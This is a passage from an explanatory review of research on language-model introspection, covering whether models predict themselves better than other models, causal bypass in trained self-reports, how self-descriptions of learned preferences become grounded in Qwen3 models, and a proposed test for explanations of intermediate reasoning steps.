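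That can't be the reason for the gap on hints, where both models saw only text. Qwen might have an advantage there because it can work through the question as if the hint were absent and see what answer it reaches. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in a similar task. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on claims about how each model would respond to altered prompts, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models guessed their own sampling temperature (which sets how random their output is) no better than they guessed that of other models. Models can learn to describe themselves, but whether they do it better than another model with equal training depends on the task.

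### Accurate reports that don't use what they describe

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show that a model's self-report can be accurate without depending on the internal value it describes. They trained models to report their own internal values, such as how active a neuron was at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports closely tracked the real values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value and asked again. For neurons in early layers, the reports sometimes followed the change, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, at any position before the last token, the reports tracked the change no better than chance.

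The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information, which the edit left unchanged. Tang and colleagues call this a causal bypass. To prevent it, they overwrote the value at random during part of the training and trained the model to report the new one:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwritten}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$$

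The first two terms measure errors on natural and overwritten values, and the last penalises changes in the model's ordinary behaviour. Training with these terms removed most of the bypass. It also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali for a model trained on English. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training.

A model that learned to explain its response to hints could also have a bypass, such as learning which kinds of question usually make it follow a hint. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change without a hint. They took the labels from its behaviour before training and penalised it for departing from that behaviour. Its answers still shifted slightly, which made some labels wrong. Where the old and new behaviour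 called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 percent of the time. The figures for two other tasks, on moral judgements and refusals, were 82 and 63 percent. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also patched activations between hinted questions and compared the effect on the answer with the effect on the explanation. Across layers and positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, against 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the model processes the same question in both prompts. The difference between the two models is better evidence that the training made the explanation share more of the computation behind the answer. The model might still produce its explanation by working through the question again. The explanation would then not be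 a record of the first pass, but it would be good enough for most users as long as the second pass resembled the first.

### When a self-description becomes grounded

A self-description is grounded if it comes from the process that it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the moment when this happens during training. They taught Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had a random set of weights $p_i$ for five attributes, including price and noise, and the right choice was the option with the higher value of

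$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value for an attribute and the minimum and maximum are the ends of that attribute's range. The training examples showed only choices and never stated the weights.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, then compared its reply with the weights they inferred from its choices. At training step 1,000, the model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the inferred weights and the intended ones, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the inferred ones. By step 3,000, the correlation for its choices had risen slightly to 0.92, and the correlation for its stated weights had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed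 them from common sense about washing machines.

Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well, but their self-descriptions didn't become accurate, and the 4B and 8B versions tended to get their weights backwards. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that how accurately a model describes its preferences depends on which layers hold them. In the 32B model, the learned preferences seemed to move five or six layers earlier as its self-descriptions improved, perhaps to where existing mechanisms could put them into words. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 14B model's 40 layers, its self-descriptions became much more accurate.

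They then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. One model in each pair described itself accurately and the other did not. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to self-description, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity, where 1 would mean identical patterns, was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, choosing and self-description both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, choosing relied most on layer 49.

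Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the scores overlap too much to classify a single model. They also built every accurate model on the step 3,000 version and every inaccurate one on the step 1,000 version, so some of the difference in similarity may come from the amount of earlier training. Still, a test that activated only the weights that mattered most for one task gave a matching result. Restoring a given share of the effect on the other task took 8 to 12 times as many weight matrices in the inaccurate models as in the accurate ones.

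### Steps of a composed task

None of these experiments tests a model's account of an intermediate result it used to reach an answer. The cue study concerns one influence, written in the prompt. The Anthropic experiments concern single concepts, and Ferrara's concerns whether a disturbance took place. Li and colleagues ask about features, hints and changes to a single recalled fact, and Tang and colleagues ask about individual values. The preferences come closest to intermediate results, since the model combines five of them in each choice, but they are standing weights that it doesn't work out along the way. Haiku's account of its addition does concern such steps, but it comes from one conversation without an intervention.

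To test whether a model's explanation draws on the computation that produced its answer, a researcher can replace an intermediate result while the model answers and then ask how it reached the answer. The replacement has to leave the answer unchanged. If John Lennon were swapped for Johnny Cash, the answer would become June Carter, and the model could infer Cash from her name without access to its earlier computation. For the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, a researcher could swap "spider" for "scorpion", which also has eight. A model that reconstructs its reasoning from the question and the answer should still name the spider. If it names the scorpion, and does so less often after a control edit of the same size, its explanation draws on the earlier computation.
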